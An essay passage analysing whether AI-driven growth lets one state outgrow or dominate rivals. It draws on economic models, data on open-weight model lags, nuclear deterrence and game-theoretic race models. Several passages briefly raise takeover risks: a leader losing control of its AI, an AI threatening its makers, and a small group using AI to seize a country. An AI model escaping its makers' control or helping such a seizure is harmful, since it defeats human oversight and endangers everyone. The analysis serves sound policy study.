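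This holds only if several conditions are met. The loss of position must depend on the ratio, because fear of the raw gap grows with the total. Extra wealth must keep its value to the state asked to accept less. If A's wants are limited in the way described above, its smallest acceptable share at k = 3 falls only from 48 to 42 percent, however large the total becomes. The cost of fighting must grow at least as fast as the prize. Finally, growth discourages a state from bidding for nearly everything only if the state would lose the growth itself when the bid failed, and recognizes this when it decides.

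Growth best overcomes objections of a fixed size. Suppose the deal between A and B would force A to close an industry worth 50 to it. The original deal creates only 24, so A would still lose even if B handed over everything it gained. If the deal creates 24,000, B can pay A the 50 and give up very little of its gain. A larger deal does not remove A's fear that B will end up 40 percent stronger, because that fear grows with the deal. B can relieve it only by accepting a smaller share or by giving A protection that does not depend on their relative wealth.

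## Does AI-driven growth widen or narrow gaps between states?

Until now, A and B have divided new wealth by bargaining. Their shares can also depend on how fast each state grows. A state that starts slightly ahead may grow faster than its rival, even if both use the same technology and neither cheats.

If A produces 1.0 a year and B produces 0.8, equal percentage growth would keep the ratio between them at 1.25. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought explored how AI could change this in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he calls speculative. Today an economy can use its output to build more machines, but not more workers. If AI and robots could do all human work, an economy could use its output to add labour too. The extra labour would produce more output, and growth would become superexponential, meaning that its percentage rate would keep rising.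 Davidson adds that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth this much.

His equation for each country's output is

Y = Y₀/(1 − cY₀t),

where Y₀ is the country's starting output, t is time and c is a growth constant. (Davidson calls the constant k, which here already stands for sensitivity to relative gains.) Under this equation a country's growth rate is always c times its output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast. The table follows A and B along the curve, with no trade or copying between them.

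| A's output | B's output | A's share | Ratio (A to B) | Highest k at which B prefers this growth to none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 56% | 1.25 | |
| 2 | 1.33 | 60% | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.86 | 78% | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.85 | 96% | 26 | 0.5 |

Both states gain in every row, so B would welcome every row if it counted only absolute gains. The last column uses the earlier ratio formula. A larger total made a fixed share easier to accept in the earlier case, but here expansion reduces B's share. The further it goes, the less B can care about its relative position and still welcome the expansion.

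The gap between A and B widens late. If A starts out growing at 3 percent a year and B at 2.4 percent, A's output doubles in 17 years, grows tenfold in 30 and a hundredfold in 33. B stays about eight years behind A on the same path, but A grows more and more in eight years. Soon after year 33, the equation makes A's output infinite, which is impossible, so it can describe only the period before growth meets some physical limit.

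### Trade, copying and the price of pulling away

The curve treats each country as a separate economy, but countries that trade grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it tried to grow alone, the other countries, with three quarters of the total, could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. On his curve, though, a bloc that starts with 51 percent has to grow almost 200-fold before its share reaches 90 percent, while one that starts with 70 percent has to grow only sixfold.

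Davidson thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The American share is already about a quarter and cannot grow eightfold, so the comparison makes sense only for the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which is now one to three. The estimate also rests on a single precedent. A bloc could hold a majority more easily, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

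No country is self-sufficient, however. Making advanced chips involves many countries, and to make them alone the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. The leader would keep its majority of world output and could still outgrow the rest. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get terms that preserve its lead.

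He argues that the loss would be brief because growth would already be very fast. On his curve, a country whose output falls to a third also grows at a third of its former rate. With ordinary growth alone, a country that had been growing at 3 percent a year would need 67 years to recover, while one that had been growing at 100 percent a year would need two.

Davidson finds the most convincing objection to be that followers can copy discoveries the leader had to make itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, a single published graph of how performance rose with computing power made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train on the outputs of any model a company sells access to, and take apart any robot they can buy.

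Davidson also expects American companies to spread the technology themselves. AI would give the United States abundant mental labour, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are elsewhere. An American AI might therefore teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. If several American companies competed to supply the AI, the German firms could keep much of the gain. Davidson leaves open the possibility that American companies would still come to own much of this foreign capital.

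To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies want to make. It would give up absolute gains for a larger share of future output, and it might not get that share. Suppose a restriction initially reduces A's output by 1 percent and B's by 2 percent. By the time A would have grown tenfold, A is 9 percent poorer than it would have been and B is only 7 percent poorer, because A was growing faster and lost more from the delay. To improve A's relative position at that date, the restriction has to do much more damage to B than to A, most plausibly by stopping B from copying.

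Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough for such an effort, which would also conflict with many Americans' values. He thinks it would be more likely if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies tried to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their export controls on chips. A bloc led by China could do the same if China were ahead.

Members of a winning bloc might also fear the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal parties outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could reassure the members, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop any part from breaking away.

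Even a successful leader might lose its lead once it reached the limits of technology and stopped growing, because the others could then catch up. Davidson suggests the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If countries claimed these resources in proportion to their output, the leader would make its share permanent without increasing it.

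Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it had more than half of world output and made a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

### When does a lead feed on itself?

Davidson treats copying as an objection to his curve, whereas *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND report, includes copying in its model as a force that works against self-reinforcement. In this model, a decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer contest it.

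The model has a leader and a follower and tracks the gaps between them in technology (x), in how widely each uses AI in its economy, or deployment (z), and in hardware (h). Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio. After the initial head start has faded, and while hardware is plentiful, the first two gaps change each year by

- technology: λx·x + β·z
- deployment: ρ·x + λz·z

The hardware gap changes by μ·y + λh·h, where y is the gap in income.

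| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on itself: negative if copying shrinks it, positive if better AI speeds up AI research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Rate at which the deployment gap closes | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Rate at which the hardware gap closes | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI widely improves it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI increases its use | 0 to 1 |
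| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

Suppose copying closes both the technology gap and the deployment gap at a rate of 0.2 a year, and β and ρ are both 0.3. A deployment gap of 1 adds 0.3 a year to the technology gap, enough to sustain a technology gap of 1.5. That in turn sustains a deployment gap of 2.25, which is larger than the one at the start, so the lead grows. If β and ρ are only 0.1, the same loop sustains a deployment gap of only 0.25, and the lead fades. In general, a lead grows in this way when

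βρ > λx·λz.

Sytsma calls this loop a flywheel. It does not require AI that improves itself, and it can work even while the follower is copying.

A shortage of hardware changes the loop, because the leader can then use only as much AI as its chips and power stations allow. That might seem to protect the follower, but a richer leader can buy more hardware. The lead still grows when

βμ > λx(λh + μ).

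If λx and λh are both −0.2 and μ is 0.05, β has to be above 0.6. If the leader puts twice as much of its extra income into hardware, so that μ is 0.1, β only has to be above 0.2. A shortage can therefore keep the follower behind if the leader reinvests quickly enough.

If λx is positive, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion, the technology gap widens by itself, and neither condition is needed for the lead to grow. How quickly investors respond to higher productivity affects the speed of divergence, but usually not whether it happens.

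Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, with values drawn at random from these ranges. Each covered 20 years and gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months.

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The lead fades | 21% |
| The lead feeds on itself, but income stays less than 100 times the follower's | 28% |
| The leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's | 51% |

In the middle row's runs, the leader ended up only about 30 percent richer on average. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how many leads faded.

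These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Five eighths of the range for λx is positive, which means Sytsma assumed an intelligence explosion in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Only about 5 percent of the other 1,500 or so runs ended with such a gap, 80 through reinvestment in hardware and two through the flywheel alone.

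The central question is therefore whether λx is positive. Sytsma set its upper limit by assuming that automated research makes AI software improve four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after others have copied what they can. The quarter is a simplifying assumption. If rivals could copy the whole speed-up, λx would not be positive.

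### Acting early and acting late

Sytsma then took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. One response, denial, restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows both its research and its construction of hardware. Another, containment, keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The figures show the share of runs in which the follower avoided the hundredfold gap.

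| Response | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Starting earlier roughly doubled the success rate of strong denial against an intelligence explosion, to about 25 percent. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force. That conclusion fits the explosion runs better than the others. In runs without an explosion, going from weak to strong denial at the same late date raised the success rate from 30 to 93 percent, though those two figures come from only about 80 runs.

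It is also unclear how a state with a fifth of its rival's income could deny that rival chips. The poorer state would need to control something its rival could not replace, or have allies that did. Acting earlier is easier, but the poorer state would then give up trade before it knew whether its rival's lead would last.

Several assumptions affect how far the results apply to real states. In the model, AI replaces human labour perfectly, although Sytsma shows that a decisive advantage is still possible with weaker substitution. The model also leaves out trade in goods between the two blocs, and it treats AI as doing what its operators want and the strength of each feedback as constant for 20 years. Nor does copying intensify in the model as the gap widens. If it did, Sytsma notes, some leads that grow without limit in the model would eventually level off, though at a very large size.

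The model also tracks only the ratio between the blocs. A run in which the follower becomes ten times richer and the leader a thousand times richer looks the same as one in which the follower stagnates and the leader becomes a hundred times richer. The simulations are therefore useful for studying relative gains, but they can't show whether the follower is better off.

### The case for convergence

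Poorer countries have often grown faster than the leading economy. Japan and later China grew much more quickly than the United States in the twentieth century, largely by adopting technologies that already existed. But catching up can take decades and may never be complete. In 2022 China's output per person was still well under half of America's.

Copying can also limit a gap without closing it. Suppose copying halves any technology gap in five years, while the leader's research keeps adding to the lead. The lead settles at about 43 percent if research adds 5 percent a year, and at about 36-fold if it adds 50 percent a year. So if AI made research much faster, the same rate of copying that kept earlier leads modest could leave a very large one.

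Researchers can measure how far the followers are behind in AI itself. Much of the evidence concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Companies sell access to closed models but keep the parameters private. The best closed models are American, and the best open-weight models are now Chinese.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that in October Kimi had passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index.

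Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked at hacking skills.

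| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, length of tasks, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Open and closed models, cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
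| Raschka | Best open model and the closed frontier, December 2026 | 93 days |

Part of the difference comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The lag is also longer for cyber skills, which matter more to a defence ministry than most other skills. When Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, came out in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it significantly below the newest frontier models.

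All these comparisons use publicly available models. American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

There is little sign that open models' lag behind closed ones is disappearing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64, but Meta's Llama 3.1 had been only 71 days behind in 2024. The AI newsletter Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up", because closed models move on to more valuable tasks as soon as open ones can do the old ones. Mozilla, however, found that the length of task open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, against 5.5 for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11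 months.

### What keeps the followers close

Chinese companies publish a great deal of their work, and USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a study for the US Congress's commission on China, credits this openness with keeping them near the frontier despite a serious shortage of computing power. Some Americans give more credit to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. American companies and security agencies stepped up their efforts against distillation in autumn 2026, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), by the Chinese commentator She Zongming. Moonshot had attributed the progress of its Kimi K3 model to its own designs, and the commentary treats the release of K3.1 Pro despite the new defences as evidence that Chinese models do not depend on copying.

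That evidence is fairly weak. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of a model that came out in July, so much of the work predates the new defences, and nobody outside Moonshot knows how well those defences worked. Only a new generation of Chinese models, trained entirely after the defences were in place, would show how much distillation matters.

When a company publishes a model's parameters, countries that could never have trained the model can use it too. But in Sytsma's terms, this narrows only the technology gap. A country with few chips and little electricity can download the same model as its rival but can't run nearly as many copies of it. The measured lags don't capture the gaps in deployment and hardware, which could be widening while the technology gap stays at a few months.

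A short, steady lag keeps a follower close to the leader only while growth is slow. If output doubles every 30 years, a state three months behind is 0.6 percent poorer than the leader. If output doubles every year, the same lag leaves it 16 percent poorer. If output ever doubled every month, the leader would be eight times as rich.

### The expansion is still a forecast

Most economists expect growth to stay slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists from October 2025 to February 2026. Their median forecast was that the US economy would grow about 2.5 percent a year to 2050. They saw a 14 percent chance that by 2030 AI would outperform all humans at many tasks and robots could do nearly all industrial work. Even then, they expected growth of only 3.5 percent.

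| Growth rate | Size of the economy doubles in | Thousandfold expansion takes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (median forecast) | 28 years | 280 years |
| 3.5% (rapid AI progress) | 20 years | 201 years |
| 7% (top of the economists' range for 2050 with rapid progress) | 10 years | 102 years |

On these forecasts, nobody alive today will see Drexler's thousandfold expansion, and no country will outgrow the rest through the mechanism that worries Davidson, which requires output to double every couple of years. The economists based this partly on doubts about the technology, but they also pointed out that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, that power plants and data centres are slow to build, and that people would remain a bottleneck in some industries. Those who expected the fastest growth thought scientific breakthroughs would outweigh these obstacles.

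The survey closed before the release of Kimi K3 and the other models from the second half of 2026, so the economists might now think rapid progress more likely. That change alone would not bring their views close to Davidson's, because they disagree with him mainly about how much output very capable AI would add.

Recent productivity figures don't yet show the kind of expansion he describes. American output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. At that pace it doubles in 33 years. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives a higher figure, which is the bureau's first estimate of growth in that quarter alone, expressed as an annual rate. Manufacturing productivity rose at a rate of only 0.3 percent, so these figures show no sign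 of machines building more machines.

Such figures cannot rule out superexponential growth, because it looks ordinary in its early years. On Davidson's curve, an economy that starts at 3 percent a year is growing at only 3.5 percent after five years and 4.3 percent after ten. A government that waited until the national accounts showed whether growth was superexponential could lose most of the time in which a response works best, according to Sytsma's model.

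## Can a lead in AI be turned into power over rivals?

If AI makes B 40 percent richer than A, A's citizens still keep everything the deal brought them unless B can use its lead to take it away or to dictate what A's government does. Powell's model covered one way to do this, a war that B expects to win. B could also charge A high prices for AI that A cannot replace, or cut off the chips A needs to build its own. If B can do none of these things, A has little reason to worry about relative gains.

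The greatest danger to A is that a rival gains a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines this as a state's ability to get its way by every means of power and to stay in that position indefinitely. This is a stronger condition than Sytsma's decisive economic advantage, since a state can pull far ahead of its rivals in income and still be unable to command them.

### Military superiority

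Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a lead in AI could quickly become power over rivals, because AI far more capable than people would speed up all military invention at once. With what they call "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also find all of a rival's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down whatever the rival fired back. Nobody has built these weapons, and the argument depends on what such an AI might invent.

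Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that a state with very advanced AI might defeat a rival that has only today's AI, but they doubt that a small lead would be enough. If AI capability were measured in levels, a state at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29.

When AI progress speeds up, a lag of a few months leaves a follower further behind in capability, just as it leaves a follower further behind in output when economic growth speeds up. If AI advances one capability level a month, a leader five months ahead is five levels ahead. At three levels a month, the same leader is 15 levels ahead.

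Followers can also shrink a lead by stealing the leader's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, of which only the highest would stop a determined attack by a capable state. They put AI companies at level two or three and doubt that a few months of work would raise them to level four or five. A follower that steals a model still needs chips and skilled staff to use it, but it doesn't have to repeat the leader's discoveries.

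An intelligence explosion, in which each AI system quickly builds a better one, would make a large lead more likely but give the leader less time to make its systems safe. If the leader lost control of them, no state would have a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider none of these arguments conclusive, partly because AI might also help companies protect their models.

### What nuclear weapons still protect

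James Fearon makes a stronger case against the idea that a lead in AI can be turned into power over rivals, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that a state that can destroy some of an invader's cities remains dangerous to invade, however good the invader's drones are. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 percent of the population of the United States, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American superiority has not stopped it from building more.

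Before nuclear weapons, Fearon writes, wars between major powers were like wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the dispute can outbid a richer opponent.

To escape this, B would need to destroy A's nuclear weapons before A could use them, or stop nearly all of those A launched. Suppose A has 200 weapons and B has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, B has only a 13 percent chance of destroying all 200. At 99.9 percent per weapon, the chance rises to 82 percent, which still leaves almost a one in five risk of losing a city. B's odds would be much better if one cyberattack could disable A's whole command system, but A can disconnect that system from outside networks.

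Fearon adds that B could never rehearse such an attack, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate how likely it was to work. A could meanwhile add decoys and hide some of its weapons. If B built an excellent missile defence, A could deliver bombs by undersea drone or smuggle them into B's territory in advance.

Fearon doubts the value of defining a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be probable. This is a fair objection to treating his conclusion as certain. But he proposes specific countermeasures, and those who expect AI to defeat deterrence have not shown how it would overcome all of them.

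Leaders' beliefs about a rival's weapons may be more dangerous than the weapons themselves. If state A wrongly thinks state B is about to neutralise A's deterrent, A may fire early in a crisis or attack B's data centres. Fearon thinks this kind of mutual fear is a likelier cause of nuclear war than a planned first strike. A lead in AI could therefore make war more likely without giving the leading state any real power over its rivals.

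If Fearon is right, nuclear-armed states can tolerate very unequal gains without fearing conquest. Most states have no nuclear weapons, though some have allies that do. Even nuclear powers have territorial disputes that neither side would risk its cities over, and Fearon accepts that AI could help a state win those. His example is a Chinese attack on Taiwan that begins by disabling American forces in the region.

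### Delays, attack and defence

A better drone design helps win a war only after factories produce the drones and soldiers learn to use them. Fearon expects the greatest military benefit to go to the state that best reorganises its arms industry, a largely political task. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. Armies need large numbers of weapons, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software.

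The time it takes to turn an invention into an equipped force gives a rival time to respond, though it does not by itself shorten the leader's lead. Suppose each state needs four years, and A copies B's invention after one year. B still has the new force to itself for a year, but A has had three years' warning before that force is ready, which it can use to look for a countermeasure or strengthen its deterrent. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because they need no factories and may give little warning.

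The value of a lead also depends on whether AI favours attack or defence. Fearon guesses that it favours defence, because attacking troops have to cross open ground and AI would help the defender find and hit them. Commanders may also lose confidence in complicated operations if they cannot tell whether an enemy has penetrated their computers. Other analysts expect AI to help attackers, for instance by inventing new biological weapons. The balance may well differ between land war, cyberattack and disease, and nobody has yet measured it for advanced AI.

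In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe extend Fearon's model of arming and war. They find that states do best when defence is very strong and worst when attackers have an intermediate advantage. States do somewhat better again if the advantage grows beyond that point, contrary to the usual assumption that an advantage for attackers makes everyone worse off.

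The example of two states that each earn 10 a year illustrates the idea, with invented figures for arms and destruction.

| Balance | Result | Average income left to each state |
|---|---|---|
| Defence very strong | Peace, with 1 each spent on arms | 9 |
| Intermediate | Peace, with 6 each spent on arms, because war would destroy 70 percent of income | 4 |
| Attack very strong | A quick war that destroys 30 percent of income and ends the need for arms | 7 |

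Bressler and colleagues point to Japan, where more than a century of civil war ended around 1600 after new weapons and military organisation made conquest easier. Two and a half centuries of peace followed.

The average in the last row combines a winner with 14 and a loser with nothing, so it should not reassure a state that expects to lose. Bressler and colleagues urge caution because leaders have often started wars they wrongly expected to be quick, as Germany did in 1941 and Iraq in 1980. The finding also depends on decisive wars doing little damage. A war between nuclear powers would do great damage unless the attacker disarmed its rival completely.

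### Economic leverage and denial of inputs

Wealth and population used to be the main sources of a state's influence. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that AI chips will become one too, because a country with enough of them can run AI workers instead of hiring people. A state that led in both models and chips could outcompete others without using military force.

A state that leads in AI could coerce its rivals only if they depended on its AI. Suppose state A gains 20 a year from using state B's AI and could gain 15 from the best alternative. If B threatens to cut A off, A should give up at most 5 a year to prevent it, however rich B is. Good open-weight models limit this kind of leverage because A can download one and keep it. They help less if A lacks the chips to run them.

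Chips are harder to replace, and their maker may keep some control over them after the sale. Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, discusses hardware that would let a supplier switch off chips remotely. He also suggests tariffs, financial restrictions and trade embargoes. He intends these as penalties for states that break agreed safety standards, but a supplier could also use them to extract other concessions.

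Nuclear weapons give a state little protection against the economic leverage of a rival that leads in AI, because a threat to start a nuclear war over a tariff is not credible. They do limit what the rival can demand, because a state told to give up its independence could credibly threaten to raise the risk of war. Economic leverage is therefore most useful for winning moderate concessions, and a government that expects to make many of them still has reason to care who leads in AI.

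A state that is behind can also deny the leader the inputs it needs. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might escalate from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. If every state believed this, none would try to build a lead large enough to coerce the others.

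Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage could buy time but see several weaknesses. Algorithms and chips would keep improving, so a state might eventually be able to develop advanced AI without a large data centre that rivals could attack. If companies learned to stop cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain. Rivals would also have to agree on which projects were dangerous enough to justify an attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that it is hard to imagine China or the United States bombing the other over work that looks harmless. But it notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba, and that a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

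### How race models count a rival's win

Game theorists can represent all these routes to power with one number that measures how much worse a rival's success is than one's own. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, called it "enmity". In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by neglecting safety. More enmity can make a disaster more likely, because a team will take bigger risks to prevent a rival's victory if it fears that outcome more.

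*Racing to the precipice* also finds that the danger can increase when teams know more about one another. The institutionalists thought that information helps states cooperate, but Keohane mostly had in mind information about whether a partner was keeping an agreement. In a race without an agreement, learning that a rival is close behind may be a reason to hurry.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage (not the W of Grieco's formula). At W = 0, a state gains as much from its rival's success as from its own, so only the absolute gain matters. At W = 1, the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states lose C, measured relative to the value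 of a safe win.

The model has four outcomes.

| Outcome | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever they expect the other to do |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects a race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| Preemption | Both race |

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses has none. With their formulas and their lower setting for technological uncertainty, two equally capable states will pause only if the cost of a catastrophe reaches the following levels.

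| Winner's advantage (W) | Cost at which a mutual pause can hold | Cost at which each pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0 | Any | Any |

Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 halves the harm a catastrophe must do for a mutual pause to be stable. At W = 1, that harm has to be considerably larger than the benefit of a safe win, but at 0.7 it can be somewhat smaller. If W is 0, a state has no reason to race, because racing adds a 15 percent risk of catastrophe to a prize it would enjoy anyway.

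A gap in capability makes a mutual pause harder. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice. At W = 1, the follower keeps racing until the harm from a catastrophe reaches 3.6, because racing is its best chance to overtake. The leader pauses once the harm reaches 1.4, even if its rival races. Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the follower races, therefore occurs between 1.4 and 3.6. At W = 0.7, the follower agrees to pause sooner, when the harm reaches 2.2.

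W combines hostility between states, the benefits that spill over to the loser, and how fast a win becomes a military advantage, so it can fall even if relations don't improve. For example, losing the race does less harm if nuclear deterrence survives or if the winner sells its AI cheaply. Roussel and colleagues chose their values of W to explore the model and did not estimate them. The 15 percent is their judgment, based on surveys of experts who were guessing about a technology that did not exist.

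### When both sides could lose everything

If A and B each lose 100 in a catastrophe, the gap between their gains is zero, so in Grieco's formula A values the outcome at −100 whatever its k is. Concern with relative gains gives A no reason to accept such a disaster, unless A cares only about its position relative to B. It would then value equal losses at zero, the same as equal gains.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use this kind of danger to argue for cooperation. They accept two assumptions behind the argument for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. From these they infer that a race would be extremely dangerous for everyone in it.

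A rival that believed it was about to lose its independence might go to war before that happened. An AI strong enough to defeat the great powers would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and a race would leave them less time to prevent that loss of control. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could use it to take over their own country.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least an 11 percent chance that the other will too, so inspectors would not have to be perfect.

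Adding k to these payoffs makes restraint harder, because racing alone becomes worth 2 + 2k and holding back alone becomes worth −2k. Before A will hold back, the confidence it needs that B will do the same rises to 33 percent at k = 1 and 78 percent at k = 3. Above k = 4, A races even if it is sure that B will hold back, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a lead in AI would give a decisive advantage, and they rate racing alone and mutual restraint equally, at 3, and holding back alone at 0. Restraint is more fragile with these figures, because any k above zero makes racing alone better than mutual restraint. However, they meant the numbers only as a ranking and may already have counted the fear of domination, in which case adding k counts it twice.

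Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows why a state might race despite the shared danger. The United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, an outcome it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. But a government might think human extinction worse than Chinese dominance. If a Chinese project also had a 10 percent chance of losing control, the United States would hold back once it considered extinction more than 2.25 times as bad as Chinese dominance.

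*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion because it assumes that the race has already begun and the rival will deploy its AI anyway. Suppose states A and B are racing to deploy an AI that is worth 100 to whichever deploys first, costs 10 to deploy, and has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each state loses 1,000. If A deploys first, it has an 80 percent chance of gaining 100, so its expected payoff is 80 − 10 − 200, or −130. If it lets B go first, its expected payoff is −200. A therefore deploys, although both states would be better off if neither did. The expected loss of 200 from a catastrophe is the same whichever state goes first, so making the catastrophe larger would not change A's decision.

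The cancellation depends on A being certain that B will deploy. If A thinks B may hold back too, A should wait unless it thinks B is more than 65 percent likely to deploy. If the catastrophe would mean a loss of 10,000, that threshold rises to 96.5 percent. A larger shared danger therefore restrains A unless it is almost sure that B will deploy anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because B is less likely to race if A does not.

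Tan contrasts this result with *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which models the period before a race begins. In that model, cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Governments that want an agreement thus have a strong reason to seek it early.

Shared danger can even encourage racing if each state trusts its own AI more than its rival's. If A thinks its own AI has a 20 percent chance of causing the catastrophe and B's has a 30 percent chance, A's expected loss from waiting while B deploys is 300 instead of 200. A now deploys if it thinks there is more than a 43 percent chance that B will. B may make the same calculation with the figures reversed.

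Sharing the prize, by contrast, reduces the incentive to deploy first, much as lowering W does. In the original example, A is 70 better off deploying first than letting B do so. If the state that comes second receives 40 percent of the value, that difference falls to 6, and if it receives half, A is better off coming second.

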